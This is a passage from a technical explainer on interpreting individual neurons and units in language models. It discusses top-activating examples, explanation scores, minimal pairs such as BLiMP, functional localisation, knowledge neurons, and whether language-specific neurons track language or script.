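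Unit 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each collection. Its top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

To test how common this was, two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Some top-activating sets came from single units, and others from directions with random weights.

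| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random sentences rarely had a pattern, so the patterns were not just imagined. But random directions did as well as single units, so a clear pattern was no evidence that a unit had a special role.

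Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content have similar vectors, and sentences from the same collection also lie close together, so the highest-scoring sentences in almost any direction tend to be neighbours. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a city will often look alike because they are in the same district, even though latitude doesn't determine architecture. The ten westernmost houses will often look alike too, and the northernmost houses in another city will have a different style.

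Several measurements support this explanation. A linear classifier separated the four collections with high accuracy. When annotators had found a pattern, the top sentences were more similar to one another, much as close neighbours are. In the Quora data, the most unusual 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them. Annotators may have contributed to the illusion, because some found almost three times as many patterns per set as others.

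BERT also had some directions with a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the pairs of unit and word showed such a trend. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four collections, so most patterns found in a single collection did not generalise. But 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, because if the order of the groups were random, a given pair would have about a one in 13 million chance of showing a trend in all four.

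These results concern residual-stream units, and there is little reason to expect those to line up with concepts. MLP neurons may be different. Gurnee and colleagues found that individual neurons in the early layers of Pythia-1B identified compound words better than random combinations of neurons did. A researcher can make the same comparison for any concept. If random combinations do as well as her top neuron, she has little reason to attribute the concept to that neuron.

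More recent work suggests that even two similar corpora can give different results. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe about 250 SAE features, scored how well each description predicted the feature's activations, and compared the ten best-scoring features across corpora. The Pile and C4 both consist largely of general web text, but on one common score their top tens overlapped less than two random sets of ten features would, and such random sets share fewer than one feature on average. The top tens from two random samples of the same corpus often overlapped no more.

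The average scores were much more stable than the rankings, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the problem. A feature can look unusually easy to interpret because of the examples that happened to be sampled. This does not show that the features themselves respond inconsistently, because the scores are a language model's ratings of written descriptions, and part of the instability could come from the model's judgments.

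### Inputs that the corpus lacks

Searching a corpus can't reveal how a neuron responds to inputs the corpus doesn't contain. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) studied a small recurrent network trained on image captions. One of its output units gives the score for "race" as the next word. The five-word sequence from the captions that activated this unit most was "finish line at a horse", which suggests that the unit is about horse racing.

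The researchers then searched for an input that activated the unit more strongly. They started with a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary at each position, adjusted the mixtures to raise the activation, and gradually forced each one towards a single word. The result contained words for both horses and motorcycles and raised the activation from 9.45 to 13.32, so the unit responded to more than one kind of racing. This was not clear from the captions because a single caption rarely mentions both.

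Poerner and colleagues point out that a unit can also seem sensitive to grammar only because the corpus contains no ungrammatical sentences. Optimised inputs can reveal this, although the resulting word strings are often hard to interpret.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised inputs to BERT without requiring them to be real words. Across 924 units, the optimised inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real words. These inputs were far from any real word, with an average similarity to the nearest one of 0.12, less than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit".

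Baeumel and colleagues conclude that real words don't faithfully show what a unit encodes. This matters less for explaining how the model processes text, because in normal use it receives only real text. They also tested words one at a time, so a unit that responds to phrases could have activated more strongly on real text than their comparison suggests.

### Scores that miss a label that is too broad or too narrow

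A check on wider text also needs a score that falls when the proposed concept is wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for this. Their introductory example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect precision, because every activation falls on an animal, but its recall is only 50%. The label "dog" has perfect recall but a precision of 67%. Only "pet" scores perfectly on both. (Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the thing to predict, so they use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round.)

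They turned this into two tests. The missing-labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels at random until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases, and to pass, it had to fall by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units.

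The table shows what happens to the scores of a neuron that perfectly matches a concept found in one of every 1,000 examples. Every score starts at 1.

| Score | Half of the labels removed | Number of labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Mean difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

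Accuracy barely changes because almost all the examples are negative whichever labels are used. The mean difference barely changes when labels are missing because true negatives far outnumber the examples that lost their labels. The same weakness gave the person neuron a score of 0.99 in the search for politicians.

Five scores passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of examples with both the concept and the activation, divided by the number with either). AUROC failed one test or the other, depending on whether the neuron was used to predict the label or the reverse. The five passing scores still did well when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random changes with real broader and narrower object categories.

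How a researcher samples the examples matters as much as which score they use. Correlation passed the extra-labels test on a random sample but failed it when half of the examples came from the neuron's highest activations. Researchers often sample this way because most random text doesn't activate a given neuron, but it makes correlation behave more like precision. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why the GPT-4 descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested scored so well at first but later had low F1 scores. They also suggest that Bolukbasi and colleagues' illusion arose partly because the annotators saw only the highest activations.

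Switching to correlation would not fix the politician search by itself. If half of the examples are politicians' names and half are random tokens, the person neuron's correlation with the label is still about 0.99. In ordinary text, where perhaps 0.1% of tokens are in politicians' names and 1% are in other people's, the correlation falls to about 0.30. The researcher needs a suitable score and a sample that has realistic frequencies or is reweighted to match them.

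Realistic samples take a lot of work to label, though. A labeler can estimate precision by judging only a sample of the neuron's activations, but to estimate recall they have to find occurrences of the concept that did not activate the neuron, and these may be rare. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is one of the main reasons human studies have usually measured only what Gurnee and colleagues call precision.

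Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The tests rely on the original labels being right and check only whether a score falls when those labels are made worse. In the invented quiz dataset, the question-mark neuron matches the label "question" perfectly, so it would get the highest correlation and F1 score.

### Properties that always occur together

Wider text would expose the question-mark neuron, because people often type questions without punctuation. It cannot help when two properties almost always occur together. For example, almost all Greek text uses the Greek alphabet, so a neuron that responds to the alphabet and one that responds to the language would fire on nearly the same tokens in any ordinary corpus. Both would have high precision and recall for Greek, and adding a billion more tokens would make little difference. To tell the neurons apart, the researcher has to write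 Greek in Latin letters or another language in Greek letters.

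## Minimal pairs and matched word substitution

Minimal pairs apply the idea behind writing Greek in Latin letters to a whole dataset. The two texts in a pair differ only in what is needed to change the property under study, so a neuron that responds to something else should respond equally to both. Much work with minimal pairs is about grammar, because changing one word is often enough to make a sentence ungrammatical.

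### What a pair cancels

"These casseroles disgust Kayla" is grammatical and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" is not, because a plural subject takes a verb without "-s". Suppose a researcher reads a unit's activation at "Kayla", and the activation is the sum of five contributions:

| Contribution | With "disgust" | With "disgusts" |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth word in the text | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A person's name | 1.5 | 1.5 |
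| Food as the topic | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Subject and verb agree | 0.4 | 0 |
| Verb ends in "-s" | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Position, name and topic make up most of the activation, but they cancel when the totals are subtracted. The remaining difference of 0.1 understates the response to agreement because the verb's ending has changed too. The researcher can correct this with a second pair, "This casserole disgusts Kayla" and "This casserole disgust Kayla", in which the grammatical sentence is the one with the "-s". The totals for this pair are 4.8 and 4.1, a difference of 0.7. The average of the two differences is 0.4, exactly the contribution of agreement.

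With $n$ pairs, the mean-difference score becomes an average of differences within pairs:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_{ij}^{+} - a_{ij}^{-}\right)$$

In a model that processes text from left to right, activations before the changed word are identical in both texts. From the changed word onwards, a unit may respond to the word itself, to the grammatical error, or to how unlikely the combination of words is.

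### Sentences against lists of non-words

A much looser contrast comes from neuroscience. To find the areas of a person's brain that process language, neuroscientists scan the brain while the person reads sentences and lists of invented words, then select the areas that respond more to the sentences. This is called functional localisation. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied it to language models, using 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". They recorded the units at the output of every layer, which makes 131,072 units in a model with 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates. They then ranked the units by Welch's t-statistic, which divides the difference between the class averages by its standard error:

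$$t = \frac{\bar a_P - \bar a_N}{\sqrt{v_P/n_P + v_N/n_N}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average size of the activation in a class, $v$ its variance and $n$ the number of texts.

Across ten models, setting the top-ranked 0.125% of units to zero lowered scores on three language benchmarks with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. When AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed the top 1%, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool" instead of "jumps over the lazy dog".

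However, the two classes share little beyond the number of words, since only the sentences have familiar words, grammar and a meaning. Non-words such as "cusarist" also tend to split into more tokens, so a position neuron could separate the classes at the last token.

AlKhamissi and colleagues separated vocabulary from syntax by also testing scrambled real words, which have no syntax, and sentences with invented content words, such as "after the bonter melivered the perlen", which have syntax but few real words. Like the human language areas, the selected units responded most to real sentences, least to lists of non-words, and at levels in between to these two kinds of text. The units labeled "language units" therefore respond to both words and syntax.

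The method worked less well for narrower abilities. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) studied 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. To find units for reasoning about other people's minds, the researchers compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Zeroing the top 1% of units did not lower scores on the matching benchmarks significantly more than zeroing random units or the least active ones. Zeroing the mathematics units affected the false-belief tasks more than zeroing the false-belief units did.

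The small number of stories may be part of the problem. A rule that selects the top 1% returns 1,310 of 131,072 units even if none of them respond to the contrast. With ten texts in each class and no real difference, chance alone would give about 1% of units a t-value above 2.55. Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of examples.

### Grammatical pairs in seven models

The casserole sentences come from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that covers 67 grammatical phenomena in English, grouped into 12 categories, with 1,000 pairs per phenomenon. A program generated the pairs from templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items, though not always the same number of words, because "visit" and "drop by" each count as one item. When human judges checked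 five pairs per phenomenon, their majority vote matched 96.4% of the labels.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that *BLiMP*'s templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but point out that both members of a pair are equally implausible. This protects the comparison within a pair, but the sentences still lack variety, so a unit that works on one template may fail on other text.

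Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used these pairs for functional localisation in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they recorded the absolute activation of every residual-stream unit at the last token of each sentence. They then computed Welch's t between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and kept the top 1% of units (870 in Gemma 3 4B).

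Welch's test treats the two classes as unrelated samples, so it ignores the pairing. Suppose a unit's activation averages 0.1 higher on the grammatical member of each pair but varies across sentences with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 pairs, Welch's t is only 2.2. If the difference within pairs has a standard deviation of 0.2, a paired test gives 15.8. Matching keeps the shared content from biasing either test, but under Welch's test that content can still hide a small, consistent response. Using absolute values also hides any unit whose activation switches between −1 and +1.

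To check whether the selected units depended on particular sentences, Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the search on each half of the data. Averaged over the models, the two resulting lists shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, while random lists would share 1%. In a control, they took only the grammatical sentences and relabelled half of them as ungrammatical. The lists from the two halves of this data shared 1.03% of their units.

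The units also affected the models' choices. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units using half of the pairs, set those units to zero, and used the other half to measure how often the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 when they set random units to zero. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek 7B to 20.91 in Gemma. The difference from random units was much smaller when they removed 5% of units (15.17 points against 12.72) or set the units to an average value instead of zero (7.88 against 5.82).

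Their main finding is that units overlap across three categories of agreement: between determiner and noun ("those horses"), between subject and verb, and between a reflexive pronoun and the word it refers to ("girls" and "themselves"). Units for a phenomenon in one category overlapped those for phenomena in the other two by an average of 15% to 23%, but those for other grammatical phenomena by only 6% to 8%. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the models treat agreement as a category of its own.

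These percentages may overstate the number of separate units involved, because each coordinate is counted separately in every layer where it differs between the classes. Layers add to the residual stream, so a coordinate that differs in one layer often still differs in the next. A few coordinates that differ across many layers could therefore account for much of an overlap.

### What the changed word and the relabelling leave open

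The control with reassigned labels rules out units that would top any list because their activations are unusually large or variable. It cannot rule out a surface difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, because using only grammatical sentences removes both kinds of difference. How much this matters depends on the pairs, which differ in various ways:

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | What changes |
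|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronoun | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | The last word |
| Determiner and noun, version 1 | Craig explored that grocery store. | Craig explored that grocery stores. | The last word |
| Determiner and noun, version 2 | Carl cures those horses. | Carl cures that horses. | The word before the last |
| Quantifier | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | A phrase in the middle |
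| "Ever" in a question | Should Monica ever grin? | Monica should ever grin. | Word order and punctuation |

If the endings in the last row hold throughout the 1,000 pairs, a question-mark detector would separate the classes perfectly, as in the quiz dataset, and would appear in both halves of the data. The control would exclude it, because every grammatical sentence ends in a question mark whichever label it gets.

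For most other phenomena, the risk depends on whether the last token is the final full stop, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues do not specify. If it is, the token is the same in both sentences, although attention can still bring in information about the word before it. If it isn't, the units for reflexive pronouns are identified at words such as "themselves" and "herself", where a token detector could respond.

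Some phenomena come in two versions, which help distinguish units that respond to a word from units that respond to an error. For determiner-noun agreement, version 1 changes the noun and version 2 changes the determiner. A unit that responds only to the noun's ending could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in version 1 but not in version 2, where the noun stays the same. The lists of units found with the two versions shared 86% of their units, so most of these units must respond to something about the combination of determiner and noun.

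Irregular verb forms give the opposite result. The participle is correct in one version ("the forgotten newspaper article" against "the forgot newspaper article") and wrong in the other ("Edward hid the cats" against "Edward hidden the cats"). A unit for wrong verb forms should appear in both lists. A unit that is simply more active after participles would score high in the first version and low in the second, so it would appear only in the first list. The two lists shared 4% of their units, less than their average overlap with the lists for unrelated phenomena, although each list was stable across halves of its own data.

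Kryvosheieva and colleagues interpret such cases as phenomena that rely on units of their own. Units that respond to particular word forms would produce the same pattern. This objection is weaker for determiner-noun agreement, because the correct phrases in the published examples include both singular and plural ones, so words such as "that" and "those" occur in both classes.

### Substituting matched words

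Mirrored pairs cannot rule out a general response to odd wording. "That horses" is rare as well as ungrammatical, so a model that predicts the next word will assign "horses" a low probability after "that". A unit that tracks how improbable a word is would appear in the lists for several types of agreement without representing agreement.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested for this by making sentences odd without making them ungrammatical. In one set of grammatical *BLiMP* sentences, they replaced the first noun with another noun from WordNet, a large dictionary database, which might turn "The waiter annoyed Kayla" into "The turbine annoyed Kayla". In a second set, they replaced a verb in the same way. They took 15 pairs per phenomenon, about 1,000 in each set, and checked by hand that the new words had not introduced grammatical errors. They then searched for the units that best separated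 the original sentences from the altered ones.

These units overlapped the agreement units by 13.33% on average. The table compares this with the other overlaps. Those are averages over the 16 agreement phenomena, with each category's published figure weighted by the number of phenomena in it.

| Units compared with those for an agreement phenomenon | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Units for other types of agreement | 21.6% |
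| Units for substituted nouns and verbs | 13.3% |
| Units for other grammatical phenomena | 7.4% |
| Random units | 1.0% |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax rather than meaning. The comparison only weakly supports this, because the agreement units overlapped more with the word-substitution units than with units for other grammatical errors. For reflexive pronouns, the overlap with other types of agreement was 15.26%, only about 2 percentage points above the average overlap with word-substitution units.

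The averages also do not show whether the same units account for both overlaps. Suppose that, of 100 units for one agreement phenomenon, 22 also respond to another type of agreement and 13 to substituted words. If all 13 are among the 22, only 9 of the units shared between types of agreement do not respond to substituted words. If none are, all 22 could be specific to agreement. One could find out by removing the word-substitution units from every list and measuring the overlap between types of agreement again.

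Some of the 13.3% overlap may come from how the substitution sets were built. Each set pools sentences from all 67 phenomena, so its units have to work across many sentence structures. Units for a single phenomenon need to work on only one or two templates, which could lower their overlap with everything else. A fairer comparison would use a pooled set of grammatical errors unrelated to agreement. It would also help to know how much the word-substitution units overlap with the units for other phenomena, since a figure of about 13% there would suggest that the overlap is not specific to agreement.

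The words are also matched only loosely. A replacement could be up to three characters shorter or longer than the original, and up to ten times rarer or more common (one unit on the logarithmic Zipf scale). Because a language has many more rare nouns than common ones, random draws from this range will tend to be rarer than the original. Some of the word-substitution units may therefore respond to word frequency rather than oddness. Matching the words more closely, with equal numbers of rarer and more common replacements, would reduce this problem.

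Testing in another language provides a different check, since a unit tied to English words should not respond to agreement in Russian. In Gemma, units for four Russian agreement categories overlapped the English agreement units by 9% to 11%, but overlapped the units for other English phenomena by only 5% to 6%. Particular words can't easily explain this pattern, because the two languages use different scripts. A general response to surprising text could still contribute, but only if it were stronger for agreement errors than for other errors.

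The Chinese results give less support, since units for number and gender in Chinese pronouns overlapped the English agreement units by about 1%, no more than chance. Only the units for classifiers, words that link numbers to nouns, overlapped more, at 4%.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared subject–verb agreement across 57 languages and found that grammatically similar languages shared more units, with a correlation of 0.46. But languages with similar grammar often also share scripts and many word forms, as Czech and Serbo-Croatian do. That pair had the highest overlap of any tested (72%). The correlation therefore does not show that the shared units respond to grammar rather than to scripts or word forms.

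### Knowledge neurons and number neurons

Researchers have also used minimal pairs to study how a neuron affects the model's output, rather than what makes it fire, and in this way have tested an influential claim about facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a few MLP neurons express a given fact, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word and scored each neuron by its contribution to the probability of the right answer. When they set the top neurons to zero, that probability fell, while other words were largely unaffected. They also used the neurons to change or erase facts without retraining the model.

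Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right word when a neuron's activation is fixed at $w$, and let $\bar w$ be its normal activation. The score is

$$\alpha = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\gamma = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The integral adds up the changes in probability as the neuron rises from zero to its normal value. The second equality holds because, by basic calculus, this total equals the probability that would be lost by setting this one neuron to zero. The selection therefore partly accounts for any fall in the right word's probability after suppression. Effects on words that played no part in the selection are more informative.

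Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar. They used the *BLiMP* pairs in which only the determiner changes, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and asked which neurons in BERT raise the probability of the correct determiner. They put each of the pairs' 283 combinations of determiner and noun into 1,000 sentence contexts and looked for neurons with high scores across most of them. The same neurons kept turning up. The procedure guaranteed only that the list would be short, because they adjusted the threshold until two to five neurons remained.

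One neuron, in layer 9, appeared for every combination with "these" or "those". Another, in layer 10, appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither appeared for combinations of the opposite grammatical number, so BERT seemed to have a plural neuron and a singular neuron.

To test this interpretation, Niu and colleagues set each neuron to zero and measured the probabilities of many other words that can stand before a noun. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely and most singular words, such as "one" and "every", more likely. Words that can precede both singular and plural nouns changed little. The plural neuron therefore does more than promote "these" and "those", the only plural words used to find it. Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker, roughly opposite effect.

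The exception was "scattered", which became significantly less likely without the plural neuron. It is grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more common with plural ones. Several other words, including "any", "all" and "unified", showed smaller effects of the same kind. Niu and colleagues argue that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, since "scattered" is grammatically neutral between singular and plural.

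The neuron might instead represent the idea of several things, which "scattered" also implies. The result for "every" counts against this, because "every student" refers to many students but behaved like a singular phrase. Co-occurrence explains the results for both words, since "every" almost always precedes a singular noun. But two words are not much evidence, and a neuron could respond to both grammar and meaning. A stronger test would check, across many grammatically neutral words, whether the effect is larger for words that more often precede plural nouns.

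The two neurons also had little influence on BERT's final choices, although they shifted probabilities in a consistent direction. BERT preferred the correct determiner in every pair before the intervention and in 94.8% of pairs after it. The effect was smaller in the three other sets of determiner pairs.

Niu and colleagues argue from this that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. For both grammar and facts, the method identifies a few neurons in the upper layers, and changing them shifts probabilities but often doesn't change the answer. They cite earlier tests on facts in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 2% and 48% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

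Their experiments with ROME, a method that edits MLP weights instead of activations, show a similar dependence on wording. After an edit, GPT-2 XL recommended seeing a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". This is evidence about ROME, not about the neurons that Dai and colleagues identified. The co-occurrence result covers only grammatical number in BERT, so it cannot show that every supposed knowledge neuron follows word associations.

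The plural neuron may also depend on a surface property of the noun. Niu and colleagues suspect that BERT detects plurals more easily than singulars because its tokeniser often splits off the plural ending as a separate token. If the neuron depends on that token, suppressing the neuron should have a strong effect before "horses" and little effect before "mice" or "children", which are also plural but lack that ending.

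## Changing the surface form while keeping the content

Comparing "mice" with "horses" changes a surface property, the separate plural ending, but keeps the concept of a plural. Researchers can do the same with whole texts. They can also do the reverse and add a surface property to texts that lack the concept. For politeness, the first test would be to reword polite requests without "please", and the second to insert "please" into weather reports. (Minimal pairs, by contrast, change the concept.)

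A concept neuron should pass both tests and a surface neuron should fail both. Some neurons would pass only one:

| What the neuron responds to | Polite request without "please" | Weather report with "please" |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Fires | Silent |
| The word "please" | Silent | Fires |
| Either of the two | Fires | Fires |
| "Please", but only in a polite request | Silent | Silent |

If a neuron does not fire in the first test, the result is ambiguous, because the model may not recognise the concept in its new form. A genuine politeness neuron would not fire on a polite request in Morse code if the model could not read Morse code. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the model understands the altered text.

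### The entropy score for language neurons

Languages suit the first test well, because a researcher can write the same sentence in a different script. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a widely used way to find the neurons to test. For each neuron, they measure the share $p_k$ of tokens in language $k$ on which the activation is above zero. They then rescale these shares to add up to 1 and compute their entropy:

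$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

The entropy is low if a neuron fires mostly in one or two languages. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, but only those that fire often enough in at least one language. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the cutoff for firing often enough was 51.5% of tokens.

The table shows how the score works for four invented neurons. Hindi and Marathi both use the Devanagari script.

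| What the neuron responds to | English | Russian | Marathi | Hindi | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2% | 2% | 2% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Hindi, but rarely | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6% | 0.40 |
| Devanagari letters | 2% | 2% | 60% | 60% | 0.84 |
| Any text | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.39 |

The cutoff removes the second neuron, which has the same entropy as the first. If the researcher had left out Marathi, the Devanagari neuron would also have had the same entropy as the Hindi neuron, and the data could not have distinguished them. Even with Marathi included, the Devanagari neuron could still be selected as language-specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages counts as specific to them if its entropy is low enough. The outcome also depends heavily on the thresholds, according to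 *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025).

Tang and colleagues applied the score to seven languages, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each. They then set each language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the large Llama 2 model's rating from 4.30 to 2.46 in Chinese, but only from 4.19 to 3.56 in French. Zeroing random neurons barely changed either rating.

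Two details suggest that some of these neurons respond to script. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, and Tang and colleagues think this is because the two languages share characters. In their published example, the model without its Simplified Chinese neurons answered in a mixture of English and Traditional Chinese characters. Traditional characters are another way to write the same language, so the model had lost the script more completely than the language. But script cannot explain every language neuron, since the French neuron in Pythia distinguished French from other languages that use the Latin alphabet.

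### The same sentences in Latin letters

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested whether language neurons respond to a language or to its script. They used two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and parallel sentences in eleven languages, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Urdu. A program romanised the sentences in non-Latin scripts (converted them to Latin letters). They ran the entropy search separately on the native and romanised texts, then compared the two lists of neurons for each language using the Jaccard similarity (intersection over union), which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

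If the neurons followed the language, the lists should be nearly the same, but their similarity was typically below 0.3, except for Spanish, which already uses the Latin alphabet. The similarity was about 0.11 in the smallest Llama model and 0.25 in the 8-billion-parameter one. For lists of equal length, this means that 20% and 40% of the neurons on each list were also on the other. Random lists would share far fewer, so the two sets are not quite as separate as the paper's term "near-disjoint" suggests.

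The romanised lists had almost no neurons in common with the English lists. Verma and colleagues conclude that models process romanised text in a space separate from both the native and English ones. However, the method makes low overlap likely. In the romanised run every language uses Latin letters, so a neuron for the Latin alphabet would fire on all of them, have high entropy and be left off the list.

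They also made a second romanised version without accents and other marks. The lists for the two romanised versions were only slightly more similar to each other than to the native-script list. Both versions use the Latin alphabet, so script alone cannot explain why their lists differ. Many of the neurons may respond to particular tokens, which can change when the spelling changes slightly.

Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect, with a similarity of about 0.60 between the lists for normal and shuffled text. The neurons therefore depend little on word order. But shuffled Hindi still consists of Hindi words in Devanagari, so neurons for the language and neurons for the script would both stay on the list. Shuffling is also a milder change than romanisation, because it keeps nearly all the tokens while romanisation replaces them.

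The similarity between lists can be low even if the neurons still fire on romanised text. Suppose the Hindi neuron in the table fires on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script, but its firing rate on Russian and Marathi tokens rises from 2% to 20% when those languages are also written in Latin letters. Its entropy rises from 0.40 to 1.03 and it may drop off the list, although its response to Hindi has not changed. A more direct test would measure how often the neurons on the native list fire on the romanised sentences.

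### Removing the stable and unstable neurons

Verma and colleagues also tested which neurons the models depend on. They divided the neurons on each normal list into those that stayed on the list after they altered the text and those that did not. In the shuffling experiment, they set the neurons to zero. In the romanisation experiment, they replaced the neurons' activations on Hindi text with their averages on English text, and vice versa. The table shows the effect on Hindi perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A value of 2 means perplexity doubled.

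| Hindi neurons changed | Llama, 1B | Llama, 8B | Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable under shuffling | 2.79 | 4.35 | 1.11 |
| Lost under shuffling | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Stable under romanisation | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Lost under romanisation | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that generation depends most on neurons that are stable under surface changes. The shuffling results for the two Llama models support this for Hindi. Romanisation gives the opposite result in these models, as the neurons that matter most appear only with the native script. The value of 0.31 also indicates disruption, since Verma and colleagues found that the smaller Llama model had often switched to English, which it predicts more easily than Hindi.

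The two experiments agree better if one ignores the word "stable", because neurons that survive shuffling can still depend on script, which shuffling does not change. When Verma and colleagues removed these neurons, the models began to mix Devanagari and Latin letters within single words. Removing random neurons did not have this effect. In both experiments, then, the Llama models relied heavily on neurons that help produce the right script.

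The Gemma results are less clear. Hindi neurons that were stable under romanisation had a larger effect than those that were not, and in one comparison even random neurons multiplied Gemma's perplexity by 2.56. In the Llama models, random neurons changed Hindi perplexity by at most about 6%.

The few neurons that are stable under romanisation may still be the best candidates for neurons that represent a language. Verma and colleagues tested how well each neuron's average activation predicted facts about a language, such as its family, grammar and sounds. Neurons on both the native and romanised lists predicted these facts better than neurons on only one list.

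### Whether script is a confound

A neuron that responds to Hindi in Devanagari could reasonably be called a "Hindi neuron". Script is arguably part of what makes a written text Hindi, and a model that reads only text encounters the language only in writing. The neuron is also a good detector of Hindi in most of the text the model will see. But the name is misleading when someone relies on the neuron to detect romanised Hindi, which is common in text messages and on social media.

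Some neurons also control the language of the output. Tang and colleagues changed a model's output language by switching language neurons on and off. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* that changing a few such neurons drastically altered how often the target language appeared. These results show that the neurons affect the output, but a neuron that makes Devanagari characters more likely would also make the output more likely to be Hindi. Asking for an answer in romanised Hindi could separate the effect on script from the effect on language, by showing whether the neurons still favour Hindi words.

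There is evidence that models can handle script separately from the rest of a language. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, switched a model's output between scripts by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer, and the meaning stayed largely the same. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they also copied the activations of five attention heads (components of the attention layers) from runs on Devanagari text into runs on romanised Hindi. Doing this throughout the answer switched the output to Devanagari for all 70 test prompts. They did not study MLP neurons, which might supply the signals these heads use.

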